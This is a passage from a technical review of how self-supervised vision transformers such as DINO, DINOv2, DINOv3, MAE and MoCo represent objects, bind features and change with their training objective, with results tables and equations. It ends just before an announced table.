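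Self-supervision reliably produces object outlines in the last layer of an ordinary ViT, but it isn't the only way to get them. CRATE's results come from retraining models with one component changed at a time, so they are better evidence about what causes the outlines than Walmer and colleagues' comparison of public models, which differ in data and training recipe as well as objective.

### DINOv2 and DINOv3

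The newer DINO models are better at most tasks, but TokenCut works much worse with them. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, 2026) reports 16.2% on VOC 2007 with DINOv2 and 26.0% with DINOv3, compared with the 68.8% that Wang and colleagues reported for the original DINO. The DINOv2 and DINOv3 scores are also below the 31.1% of EdgeBoxes, an older method based on image edges.

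High-norm tokens could explain part of DINOv2's low score, but DINOv3 has registers to absorb them. TokenCut's cosine similarity threshold of 0.2 is another possible cause. If the keys of a newer model share a large common component, nearly all pairs of patches exceed the threshold, and the graph has no clear place to cut. The decline of patch features during long training may also contribute.

Rawlekar and colleagues argue that TokenCut uses the wrong heads. Their method, Object-DINO, computes the similarity between patches in every head of every layer, separately for queries, keys and values, and averages the three maps. It then groups the heads into five clusters and keeps the cluster with the most heads from the last layer. It builds TokenCut's graph using only the similarities in these heads.

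| Model and method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, TokenCut | 16.2% | 18.3% | 11.9% |
| DINOv2, Object-DINO | 25.7% | 30.7% | 19.7% |
| DINOv3, TokenCut | 26.0% | 30.3% | 19.8% |
| DINOv3, Object-DINO | 30.8% | 36.0% | 23.4% |

For DINOv3 on VOC 2007, choosing heads only from the last layer raised the score to 27.5%, and adding heads from earlier layers raised it to 30.8%. Most of the gain comes from the earlier layers, which agrees with Walmer and colleagues' finding that attention separates objects from background well before the end of the network. Rawlekar and colleagues found the same spread across layers in MAE, but the maps were noisier.

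These scores are weak evidence of how well the newer models represent objects in general. With LOST, Darcet and colleagues got 55.4% on VOC 2007 from a DINOv2 ViT-L with registers, more than twice what Object-DINO gets from DINOv2. So the low TokenCut scores may depend as much on the model version and the method's settings as on what the patches contain. Object-DINO also separates only foreground from background. Telling two overlapping dogs apart would require patch tokens that also encode which object they belong to.

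## Whether patches encode which object they belong to

Given a photograph of two dogs on a lawn, a network might separate dog from grass, group all the dog patches together, or tell which patches belong to which dog. A network can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, and TokenCut needs only the first ability. Engstler, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Features for Learning Unsupervised Instance Segmentation*, clustered the last-layer keys of frozen ViT-B/16 models and measured how well the clusters recovered the true object masks in COCO. When an object was the only one of its category in the image, recall was 21.0% with DINO and 16.8% with MAE. When there was exactly one other object of the same category, MAE did better, with 8.6% recall to DINO's 5.9%. DINO's clusters tended to merge objects of the same category, while MAE's tended to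 divide the image by location.

### The same-object probe

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes on pairs of patch tokens to predict whether both patches lie on the same object. For tokens $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ from the same layer, the two main probes compute the scores

$$s_{\text{lin}} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{y} + b, \qquad s_{\text{quad}} = \mathbf{x}^\top W\mathbf{y} + b$$

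and a sigmoid turns the score into a probability. The matrix $W$ is symmetric, so the order of the patches doesn't matter.

The linear probe cannot compute whether two patches belong to the same object. Suppose each token is a single number, $+1$ for patches of dog A and $-1$ for patches of dog B. Two patches of A then score $2w+b$, two patches of B score $-2w+b$, and a mixed pair scores $b$. Whatever $w$ is, the two same-dog pairs cannot both score higher than the mixed pair, because their average is $b$. The product of the two numbers does distinguish them, since it is $+1$ for same-dog pairs and $-1$ for the mixed one. The argument also holds for longer vectors. A linear probe can still do better than chance, for instance by learning that sky patches usually belong to large regions.

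A quadratic form is also a natural choice because attention scores have the same form, apart from normalisation, with $W_Q^\top W_K$ in place of $W$. So an attention head could in principle use any relation that a quadratic probe can detect.

Li and colleagues also tested a quadratic probe with a diagonal $W$, which compares the tokens one dimension at a time, and two probes that label each patch separately. The class probe predicts a probability for each object category and multiplies the two patches' predictions:

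$$s_{\text{class}} = \sum_c p_c(\mathbf{x})\,p_c(\mathbf{y})$$

If the class probe assigns both patches to "dog" with probability 1, it gives the pair a score of 1 even when they show different dogs. The identity probe works the same way, but with individual objects instead of categories. In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe outperformed all the others from the middle layers on. Li and colleagues conclude that the tokens encode more than category and that the information is spread over many dimensions. However, the class and identity probes were trained to label patches rather than to judge pairs, which may explain part of the gap.

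The table gives the quadratic probe's accuracy at each model's best layer on ADE20K. Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of pairs.

| Model | Accuracy | Best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-giant | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 0.65 |
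| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 0.13 |

The probe removes 64% of the baseline's errors with DINOv2-Large but only 14% with MAE. A single threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings reaches 77.16% accuracy, slightly more than the full probe achieves with MAE. Li and colleagues take the difference between models as evidence that only some training objectives lead models to acquire object binding, the grouping of an object's parts into a whole.

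The comparison favours DINOv2 because that model processed each 518-pixel image whole. To give CLIP the same patch grid, Li and colleagues cut the enlarged image into separate 224-pixel crops. Patches in different crops could not exchange information, and every crop used the same position embeddings.

### Identical cars and shuffled tokens

To isolate the part of a token that encodes which object it belongs to, Li and colleagues placed four identical red cars in one image, aligned with the patch grid in the same way. They subtracted each patch token of car A from the matching tokens of cars B, C and D. Because the cars have the same pixels, this should cancel most of the content. The differences formed three well-separated clusters, one each for B, C and D, along the first three principal components (the directions in which they varied most). Li and colleagues conclude that the same-object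 signal lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

But matching patches of two cars are always the same distance apart in the image, so any remaining position information would also produce such clusters. The centres of any three clusters lie in a plane, so with only four cars the differences between clusters could not have spanned many dimensions.

In DINOv2-Large, the probe distinguished two identical cars in the middle layers but increasingly classified their patches as the same object towards the end. Position also became harder to decode late in the network, which fits the idea that position distinguishes identical objects.

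The evidence that the network uses this signal is weaker. In the middle layers, the probe's scores correlated with the next layer's attention weights at 0.163 and 0.201 in the two examples shown. These correlations account for at most 4% of the variation in attention, and both the scores and the weights could be higher for pairs of patches that are close together or similar.

At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, Li and colleagues also took the component that the probe reads, shuffled it among each image's patches, and retrained the segmentation classifiers. Overlap fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for categories and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects, and the DINO loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they replaced each patch's component with the average over its true object, overlap for individual objects rose from 35.1% to 37.0%, which is unsurprising because the averaging uses the true masks. The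 shuffling shows that something in this component matters, but it doesn't show that the same-object signal is responsible, because there is no comparison with shuffling an equally large random component. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

### Distance, size and category

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used the same kind of probe to find out which pairs it gets right. For two patches of one object at a distance of $d$ patches, the average probability that the probe assigns to "same" follows

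$$P(\text{same}\mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

With DINOv3 on COCO, it fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted $\lambda$ was 5.5 patches, so the part that depends on distance halves about every four patches. CLIP showed a similar decline. Every type of probe showed a drop, though its size varied.

On ADE20K, the probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of 2 to 4 patches but only 61.6% on objects of 64 or more. Object size made little difference among pairs the same distance apart, so the probe does worse on large objects mainly because they contain more distant pairs. The probe grouped parts such as a handle with the whole object. Occlusion had almost no effect once Singal compared objects of equal size.

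The probe also correctly separated objects of the same category 12 to 13 percentage points less often than objects of different categories, even at matched distances. A classifier based on cosine similarity had a gap of only 5 to 6 points. On COCO the gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches.

Singal attributes the decline with distance to the representation because three types of probe all show it. But all three were trained on pairs that were not matched for distance. In such pairs, nearby patches belong to the same object more often, so a probe can learn to use distance as a clue. It can learn to use category in the same way. The probes may therefore be partly responsible for these weaknesses.

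They still change what the 90% figure means. Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, reconstructed Li and colleagues' sampling and found that only 1.0% of the pairs came from two objects of the same category. A probe that labeled all of those pairs "same" would lose just one percentage point. For pairs sampled this way from PASCAL VOC images, knowing only whether two patches share a category gives an AUC of 0.948. (AUC is the chance that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5.) The 90% is good evidence that DINOv2's tokens separate objects from background and from objects of other categories, but it provides very little evidence that they separate objects of the same category, such as two dogs.

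### Two objects of the same category

Sabri and colleagues built a test in which these clues don't help. Both patches in every pair lie on objects of the same category, and each distance and direction between patches has as many same-object pairs as different-object pairs. They compared tokens, values, queries and keys by cosine similarity, without training a probe, and also used the attention scores and weights directly. They chose the best layer and head on 102 VOC images and tested them on 101 others. The last column of the table gives the best of four measures, which gives it a slight advantage.

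| Model (ViT-B) | Whole tokens | Values | Queries, keys or attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.593 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| DINOv2 | 0.563 | 0.636 | 0.795 |
| DINOv3 | 0.605 | 0.596 | 0.810 |
| MAE | 0.621 | 0.700 | 0.812 |
| CLIP | 0.627 | 0.648 | 0.779 |
| Supervised | 0.596 | 0.598 | 0.648 |

Similarity between whole tokens barely distinguishes two objects of the same category, but the queries and keys in certain attention heads distinguish them fairly well. The tokens must contain this information, since the network computes the queries and keys from them. In the same heads, the values were better at preserving category.

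MAE has the highest score here, but it came last in Li and colleagues' comparison, and Singal found its same-object signal near chance (an AUC of 0.54, from one layer and one probe). A test in which category is a useful clue can underrate a model whose tokens carry little information about category. The claim that MAE lacks object binding therefore depends heavily on the test.

To see how these heads work, Sabri and colleagues computed the average place to which each patch attends, which they call its attention address:

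$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_i = \sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\,\mathbf{p}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_j$ is the grid position of patch $j$, and $\tilde A_{ij}$ are the attention weights rescaled to sum to 1 over the patches. In one head of DINOv2's tenth layer, patches on the same object tend to have similar addresses, even when they look different. For pairs of different body parts, such as a head and a torso, the addresses predicted whether both belonged to the same person with an AUC of 0.935. Pixel-identical copies of a zebra had separate addresses. When one copy moved, its address shifted by 4.7 patches on average, compared with 1.0 for the copy that didn't move.

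The head can aim at a region because its keys contain position. Averaged over many images, the key at row $r$ and column $c$ closely follows a quadratic function of $r$ and $c$. A query therefore gives each place a score of the form

$$F(r,c) = \alpha r + \beta c + \gamma r^2 + \delta c^2 + \epsilon rc$$

plus a part that depends on the image's content. The five coefficients come from the query, and they can place a smooth peak over one object. In 215 images, Sabri and colleagues took a patch on person A and gave its query the coefficients of a patch on person B. The head's attention to B minus its attention to A rose from −0.50 to +0.22. Random changes of the same size that left the coefficients alone had almost no effect (−0.49). Two later heads still favoured A, so the edit controls where one head reads without changing which person the network as a whole assigns the patch to.

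Clustering patches by these coefficients also separated repeated objects better than clustering DINOv2's final tokens. Agreement with the true objects was 0.615 for the coefficients and 0.289 for the final tokens, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. These scores cover only patches known to lie on objects, and the method splits the background into fragments.

Other heads seem to contribute by following contours. In *I Walk the Line* (2026), Tartaglini and Lepori identified heads whose attention between neighbouring patches is strongest when a curve continues smoothly from one to the next. Removing these heads lowered a same-object probe's performance more on intact objects than on scrambled ones.

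### Which colour goes with which shape

Binding can also mean representing which features belong together. An image with a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one with a blue square and a red circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, ran DINOv2-Large on images of 18 coloured shapes and estimated how much a probe could reduce the uncertainty about which combinations were present. A linear probe on the class token reduced it by 14.3%, a quadratic one by 44.9% and a deep network by 48.5%. A probe with its own attention step, applied to all the patch tokens, reduced it by 92.2%.

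The class token therefore loses about half of this information, at least in a form these probes can read. The patch result may not depend on links between patches, because the shapes did not overlap and the probe's attention almost always peaked on a patch of the right shape. A single patch token could therefore supply both colour and shape.

### Comparison with human judgements

*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on a similar task. Seventy-two students saw two dots on a photograph and pressed a button to say whether both were on the same object. The 1,020 trials used 255 COCO images, each shown with four pairs of dots. The second dot was either near the first or far from it, and either on the same object or on a different one, with distances matched between same-object and different-object pairs.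 The students were right 90% of the time. They answered faster when the dots were on the same object, and fastest when those dots were also close together.

For each of nine models, Adeli and colleagues trained a small network on the final features at the two dots. They trained one version to answer "same" or "different" using about 30,000 other examples. They trained another to predict the students' average reaction time on each trial and tested it on trials left out of its training. The agreement score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual times, divided by 0.42, the correlation between the reaction times of two halves of the students.

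| Model | Correct answers | Agreement with reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 91.9% | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 89.0% | 0.77 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt | 86.7% | 0.76 |
| MAE ViT-B | 80.7% | 0.74 |
| DINO ViT-B | 76.5% | 0.71 |
| Supervised ViT-B, ImageNet-21k | 72.2% | 0.59 |
| Supervised ViT-B, ImageNet-1k | 70.6% | 0.59 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21k | 67.4% | 0.56 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1k | 60.0% | 0.47 |

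ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and its DINOv3 version was trained to imitate a DINOv3 transformer. DINOv3's ViT-B is about as accurate as the students, but the trials were not restricted to objects of the same category, so this result doesn't show that the model can distinguish two similar objects.

A score of 0.83 means that the model predicts one half of the students' times 83% as well as the other half's times do, not that it captures 83% of what can be predicted. The other half's times are noisy too. If the noise in the two halves is independent, a perfect model would correlate with either half at about $\sqrt{0.42} \approx 0.65$, compared with DINOv3's 0.348, and so would score about 1.5.

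An earlier paper, *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023), analysed the same experiment without training on reaction times. Its method grew a region from the central dot to similar neighbouring patches and counted the steps until the region reached the other dot. The number of steps correlated with reaction times at up to 0.252 for DINOv2 and about 0.1 for two convolutional networks.

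In the 2026 comparison, models whose patches were more similar within objects than across them also agreed better with the students (a rank correlation of 0.95 across the nine models). To test whether patch similarity matters, Adeli and colleagues retrained the last block of the supervised models to classify images while also reproducing DINOv3's table of similarities between patches. Agreement rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70 in the two supervised ViTs, with no change in ImageNet accuracy. Training them to reproduce DINOv3's class token instead did not improve agreement. Patch-level training therefore makes a supervised network's features more useful for predicting human grouping. However, the class-token training gave the patches no direct training signal, so the comparison can't show that similarities work better than other patch-level targets.

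## How the training objective shapes the internals

MAE and DINO differ mainly in the loss that training minimises, yet they can produce very different summaries of an image even with the same architecture and training photographs. Walmer and colleagues classified ImageNet images by comparing their final class tokens with those of labelled images. Using ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet without labels, they classified 76.1% of images correctly with DINO and 45.2% with MAE.

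### Contrastive and masked losses

Contrastive training takes two randomly cropped and distorted views of each of $n$ images, $X_i^{(1)}$ and $X_i^{(2)}$, and turns each view into a single vector. With $s$ for the similarity of two such vectors and $\tau$ for a temperature, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(X_i^{(1)},X_i^{(2)})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(s(X_i^{(1)},X_j^{(2)})/\tau\big)}$$

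A contrastive loss, such as the one MoCo v3 uses, is computed from a vector that summarizes the whole image. The loss is small when this vector stays the same across views of one photograph and differs between photographs. Because the loss depends on the patch tokens only through this vector, it does not directly penalize them for all becoming alike. DINO does not compare an image with others, but it also matches whole-image outputs, and most comparisons group it with the contrastive methods.

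Masked training hides a set $\mathcal{M}_i$ of patches in each image and scores the network's prediction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{i,p}$ for each hidden patch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{M}_i}\lVert \mathbf{x}_{i,p}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{i,p}\rVert^2$$

In masked image modeling, the model makes a separate prediction for each hidden patch, and the visible patches nearby are often the most useful information for it. The loss has no term that compares one image with another. MAE hides 75% of the patches and leaves the prediction to a separate decoder, which it discards after training. SimMIM has only a shallow prediction layer on top of the vision transformer. BEiT hides about 40% of the patches and predicts a code for each one instead of its pixels.

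### Attention that ignores the query

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, compared ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet using either MoCo v3 or SimMIM. Attention distance was much higher in the MoCo models, especially in the later layers. Across heads in these models, two patches in different parts of the image had almost the same attention map, which followed the outline of the object. In the SimMIM models, each patch attended mainly to its surroundings and to similar patches.

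To measure how much attention depends on the query, Park and colleagues pick a query patch $q$ at random, pick a second patch $k$ with probability equal to its attention weight, and compute the normalised mutual information

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. The score is 0 if every query has the same attention map, and 1 if each query puts all its weight on a different patch. In the later layers it was much lower for MoCo than for SimMIM. DINO behaved like MoCo, while MAE and BEiT behaved like SimMIM. A low score alone does not show that the heads have found an object, because uniform attention and a sink shared by all queries would also score 0. For that, the evidence is the maps themselves.

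When every query has the same attention map, a head adds the same vector to every token. As with a broadcast sink, this shifts the average of an image's tokens but not the differences between them. Park and colleagues saw this in MoCo, whose attention layers pushed the averages of different images apart but barely increased, and sometimes reduced, the spread of tokens within an image. SimMIM's layers mostly increased that spread instead of separating the averages.

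More capacity did not make MoCo's attention more varied. Going from ViT-Small to ViT-Base, which has more heads, made the heads of SimMIM more diverse but hardly changed those of MoCo. Going from Base to Large mostly gave MoCo extra layers that changed the tokens little. (The Small and Large models trained for only 100 epochs, and the Large one used a quarter of the usual batch size.)

An experiment by Park and colleagues supports the link between long-range attention and image-level features. When they restricted MoCo's attention to smaller and smaller neighbourhoods, linear probe accuracy fell, while accuracy after fine-tuning the whole network rose.

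One study comparing contrastive and masked training concludes that contrastive training is unsuitable for dense tasks because it makes patch tokens too alike. Published object detection results on COCO support this, since they favour masked training. But in the study's own segmentation test on ADE20K, MoCo (contrastive) scored 39.7% and SimMIM (masked) scored 35.4%. MoCo's tokens evidently remain different enough for segmentation, presumably because the residual stream carries forward what they already contained.

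### Shape, texture and spatial frequency

Tokens can vary slowly across the grid, as with the outline of a large object, or quickly, as with fine texture. Park and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the tokens and compared the strength of the highest and lowest frequencies. High frequencies were much weaker in MoCo than in SimMIM.

MoCo and SimMIM were also compared using linear classifiers. On Stylized ImageNet, whose images have altered textures, MoCo relied on shape more than SimMIM did, and even more than a supervised ViT. Adding high-frequency noise to ordinary images lowered SimMIM's accuracy much more than MoCo's. Both differences shrank after fine-tuning.

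These results may not come from the loss alone. MoCo v3 randomly blurs its training images and distorts their colours, whereas MAE, for example, uses only random crops. Blurring removes high frequencies, so training a network to give the same output for sharp and blurred views directly encourages it to ignore those frequencies. Park and colleagues did not vary the distortions separately from the loss.

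### Early layers, late layers and a combined loss

Linear probes predicted an image's class more accurately from SimMIM's features in the early layers and from MoCo's in the late ones. SimMIM's accuracy peaked before the last layer and then fell, and its peak was below MoCo's. Park and colleagues suggest that SimMIM's last layers act as a decoder, turning features back into local detail, because the method has no proper decoder. MAE has one, and its later layers, except the last, keep their high frequencies.

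Walmer and colleagues found a similar pattern with CKA. In BEiT, which also lacks a separate decoder, the late layers resemble the early layers more than they resemble the middle ones. MAE's Large and Huge versions also have this pattern, though its Base version does not, so the last layers can take on decoding work even when the model has a separate decoder.

Park and colleagues tested which layers matter by resetting a few blocks to random weights before fine-tuning. Resetting early blocks hurt SimMIM considerably more than MoCo, while resetting late blocks did SimMIM little harm. They ran each version once, with the same fine-tuning settings for both models.

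If masked training mainly benefits the early layers and contrastive training the late ones, a network trained on both losses might get both advantages. Park and colleagues minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$$

| Training | iNaturalist 2018 (species) | ADE20K (segmentation) |
|---|---|---|
| SimMIM ($\lambda=0$) | 62.1% | 35.4% |
| Both ($\lambda=0.2$) | 68.8% | 42.2% |
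| MoCo ($\lambda=1$) | 66.2% | 39.7% |

The combined model also outperformed both SimMIM and MoCo on ImageNet, with a linear probe and after fine-tuning. Its early layers had varied attention and strong high frequencies, as in SimMIM, while its last layers had attention maps that were nearly the same for every query, as in MoCo. The combined loss does not assign either objective to particular layers, so this difference between layers arose during training.

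### Six training methods compared

The six models that Walmer and colleagues compared also include a supervised ViT and CLIP. To see where heads attend relative to the query patch, they centred each patch's attention map on that patch, then averaged the maps over 5,000 images. Some local heads attend almost only to the patch itself, some to a round neighbourhood, and some to a strip along a row or column. Others attend to a point at a fixed offset, such as the patch directly above.

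All 20 models in their extended collection had these offset heads, and some of the larger ones had diagonal offsets. In the supervised and contrastive models, including CLIP, they typically occur only in the first three to six layers, while MAE and BEiT also have them deeper in the network. Offset heads may explain an exception that Park and colleagues noticed, where a few heads in MoCo's third layer have a mutual information close to 1, as a head would if each query attended to its own neighbour.

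Walmer and colleagues believe that offset heads are necessary, because a head with a symmetrical neighbourhood can detect that two features are close but not which is on the left. Offset heads appear in every model, which fits this idea, but nobody removed them to test it. Cordonnier and colleagues had already seen heads with fixed offsets in small networks in 2019.

In all six models, attention distance started high and dipped around layers 3 to 6. It then rose again in the supervised ViT, CLIP, DINO and MoCo, but stayed lower in MAE and BEiT. Model size and patch size made little difference to this pattern.

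CKA between the models' final layers gave different groupings for class tokens and patch tokens. The class tokens of DINO and MoCo were very similar, and those of the supervised ViT and CLIP were moderately similar to them. MAE's class token was as similar to those of DINO and MoCo as to BEiT's, although MAE's training applies no loss to its class token. For the patch tokens, DINO, MoCo and MAE formed a group, and BEiT was less similar to them. The supervised ViT was also fairly similar to DINO and MoCo, but CLIP was not close to any of the other models.

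In the extended collection, the patch tokens of most supervised and CLIP models resembled neither each other nor those of the self-supervised models. Walmer and colleagues attribute this to the supervised and CLIP losses, which apply only to the class token and so leave the final patch tokens unconstrained. But DINO's loss also applies only to the class token, so this cannot be the full explanation. Another possible explanation is that a few extreme vectors can distort CKA, since the supervised ViT and CLIP are the models whose late attention concentrates on a few scattered patches. A CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, which shows this pattern only weakly, did resemble DINO and MoCo more closely, but so did the supervised ViT-B/16, which shows it clearly.

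Training method matters much more for some tasks than for others. The table gives each model's score at its best layer, with the layer in brackets. The keypoint task is to match a point on one object, such as the tip of an ear, to the same point on another object of the same type.

| Model (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | Keypoints matched |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.8% (12) | 28.6% (9) |
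| CLIP | 75.8% (12) | 30.7% (8) |
| DINO | 76.1% (12) | 28.3% (9) |
| MoCo v3 | 71.6% (12) | 25.9% (9) |
| MAE | 45.2% (12) | 22.7% (11) |
| BEiT | 26.8% (8) | 24.1% (8) |

The supervised model has an advantage in the first column because it learned from ImageNet's labels. But even among the four models trained without labels or captions, classification scores differ by up to 49 points and keypoint scores by less than 6. The best keypoint layer is never the last one.

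### A theorem about attention collapse

The comparisons above use trained models, so they cannot show how a loss leads to an attention pattern. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024) proved for a simplified case that masked training leads to varied attention maps and contrastive training leads to uniform ones.

The synthetic images come from several clusters, and each cluster divides the $P$ patches into areas in its own way. All patches in area $j$ contain the same feature vector $\mathbf{v}_j$, multiplied by a strength $z_j$ that varies between images. The feature vectors of different areas are orthogonal. One area, called global, has about $P^{\kappa_c}$ patches, and each local area has about $P^{\kappa_s}$, where $\kappa_c > 0.5 \ge \kappa_s$. With 10,000 patches, $\kappa_c=0.9$ and $\kappa_s=0.4$, the global area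 has about 4,000 patches and each local area about 40.

The network is a single attention head with no MLP or residual connection, and its values are the patch contents. Training adjusts only the matrix that combines queries and keys. This matrix starts at zero, so every patch initially attends equally to all others.

Take a hidden patch $p$ in area $j$, and let $a_{p,i}$ be its total attention to the visible patches of area $i$. The network predicts

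$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_p=\sum_i a_{p,i}\,z_i\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

but the true content is $z_j\mathbf{v}_j$. Since the features are at right angles, attention to any other area adds only error. The masked loss is therefore lowest when each patch attends to its own area, which differs from patch to patch.

In the contrastive version, the network averages the outputs of all patches. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar a'_i$ are the average attention to area $i$ in two views of an image, the similarity of the views is

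$$s=\sum_i z_i^2\,\bar a_i\,\bar a'_i$$

With all strengths equal to 1, the similarity between the two views is 1 if every patch attends to the same area, but $0.25+0.25=0.5$ if half the patches attend to one area and half to another. Varied attention therefore makes the views less similar. The start of training determines which area the patches come to attend to. Under uniform attention, the global area in the example receives 40% of the weight and each local area 0.4%, so the global feature gets larger updates and stays ahead.

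Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent leads to different attention patterns under masked and contrastive training. After masked training, a hidden patch puts nearly all its attention on visible patches in its own area, whether that area is global or local. After contrastive training, every patch puts nearly all its attention on the global area, with high probability.

The order in which masked training learns depends on the imbalance

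$$\Delta = (1-\kappa_s) - 2(1-\kappa_c)$$

For a patch in a local area, the initial push away from the global feature is about $P^{\Delta}$ times as strong as the push towards the feature of its own area. In the example, $\Delta=0.4$ and the ratio is about 40, so the model first learns not to attend from the patch to the global area, and only then learns to attend to the patch's own area. When $\Delta$ is clearly negative, the model learns to attend to the patch's own area directly. Contrastive training collapses in both cases.

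The two versions of the model differ slightly, because in the contrastive one a patch's query contains only its position, not its content. A larger gap between the theorem and real images is that the theorem's global area is the biggest one, which in many photographs is the background, whereas the shared maps in MoCo and DINO follow the object. The theorem can therefore explain why the maps are alike but not why they follow the object.

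Huang and colleagues also measured the last layer of four real ViT-B/16 models. For each query, they listed the coordinates of the most attended patches, then computed the distance between these lists for different queries. Attention varied more across queries in MAE than in MoCo, DINO or the supervised DeiT. Since DeiT learns from labels, attention maps that are nearly the same for every query seem to result more generally from training on whole-image targets.

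### A patch loss that predicts features

Recent models combine the two kinds of training. *Sapiens2* (2026) adds a contrastive loss on the class token to the reconstruction of hidden patches. The patch loss that DINOv2 and DINOv3 add to DINO's is called iBOT. For each patch $r$ in the set $\mathcal{M}$ hidden from the student, the student's probabilities $\mathbf{p}_r$ should match the probabilities $\mathbf{q}_r$ that the teacher computes from the whole crop:

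$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{M}}\mathbf{q}_r\cdot\log\mathbf{p}_r$$

MAE learns to predict pixels, whereas teacher-student methods train the student to match the teacher's learned outputs. If the teacher gives two differently textured patches of a wall the same output, this objective doesn't train the student to tell them apart.

### Patch features that decline in long training

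Patch tokens can get worse during training even with the patch loss. Siméoni and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 repeatedly with linear probes as it trained. Accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, but segmentation on PASCAL VOC began to fall after about 200,000 steps and ended below its early level. A ViT-giant showed a similar decline. Maps of the similarity between one patch and all others were smooth and well localised at 200,000 steps, but by 600,000 many unrelated patches had become similar to the chosen one.

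During training, the similarity between the class token and the patches rose steadily, which suggests that the patches took on more image-level content at the expense of local content. Siméoni and colleagues describe the whole-image loss as gradually dominating the patch loss. High-norm tokens did not cause this change, because the models had registers and the patch norms stayed stable.

The decline occurs with other methods too. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (2025) attributes it to patch features coming to occupy too few dimensions in MoCo v3 and to classes becoming harder to separate in DINO. Choosing an earlier checkpoint improved segmentation by 3.0% on average. *CODI* (2026) trained DINOv2 on ImageNet for 800 epochs and found that the class token's attention concentrated on a few distinctive patches, such as a cat's eyes and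 mouth, instead of the whole animal.

The remedy in DINOv3 is Gram anchoring. It takes an early checkpoint, whose patch features were still good, as a second teacher. Let $\mathbf{X}_S$ and $\mathbf{X}_G$ hold the patch tokens of the student and of this Gram teacher, one per row and scaled to length 1. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert \mathbf{X}_S\mathbf{X}_S^\top - \mathbf{X}_G\mathbf{X}_G^\top \right\rVert_F^2$$

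The loss adds up the squared differences between two Gram matrices, each a table of cosine similarities between all pairs of patches. Rotating all the student's tokens together leaves the loss unchanged, so the features can keep developing as long as the similarities between patches stay the same.

Siméoni and colleagues added the Gram loss after a million steps, when the patch features had already degraded, and performance on dense tasks improved within 10,000 steps. In a second version, they gave the Gram teacher images at twice the resolution and downsampled its finer feature map to match the student's grid.

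| Gram teacher | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K overlap | NYUv2 depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 50.3% | 0.307 |
| Step 200,000 | 88.0% | 53.6% | 0.285 |
| Step 200,000, double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7% | 0.281 |
| Step 100,000, double resolution | 87.9% | 55.7% | 0.284 |

Correcting the patch similarities restored performance on dense tasks, which is better evidence than the similarity maps that disordered similarities caused much of the decline. Part of the gain in the last two rows probably comes from the finer detail in the larger images rather than from correcting the similarities. A Gram teacher from step one million worked worse, as expected if its similarities were already poor. The new loss also made the iBOT loss fall faster but hardly affected the DINO loss. The smaller DINOv3 models, which were trained to match the 7B model's outputs, did not need Gram anchoring.

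### Appearance and correspondence

Segmentation scores cannot show whether a model keeps fine detail, because all the windows and bricks of a building get the same label. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested two local properties separately in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*. They trained DINO with and without the iBOT loss at four model sizes, each for 300 epochs on ImageNet.

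The first test, for appearance, measures how well a linear decoder can recover a patch's colours, edges and texture from its token. The second, for correspondence, enlarges a small crop of an image and matches each of its patches to the most similar patch of the full image. A match counts as correct if it falls inside the cropped area. If the crop covers 10% of the image, random matches would be correct about 10% of the time.

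Each pair of numbers in the table shows the score without and with iBOT, and the last column shows the change in correct matches in the final block.

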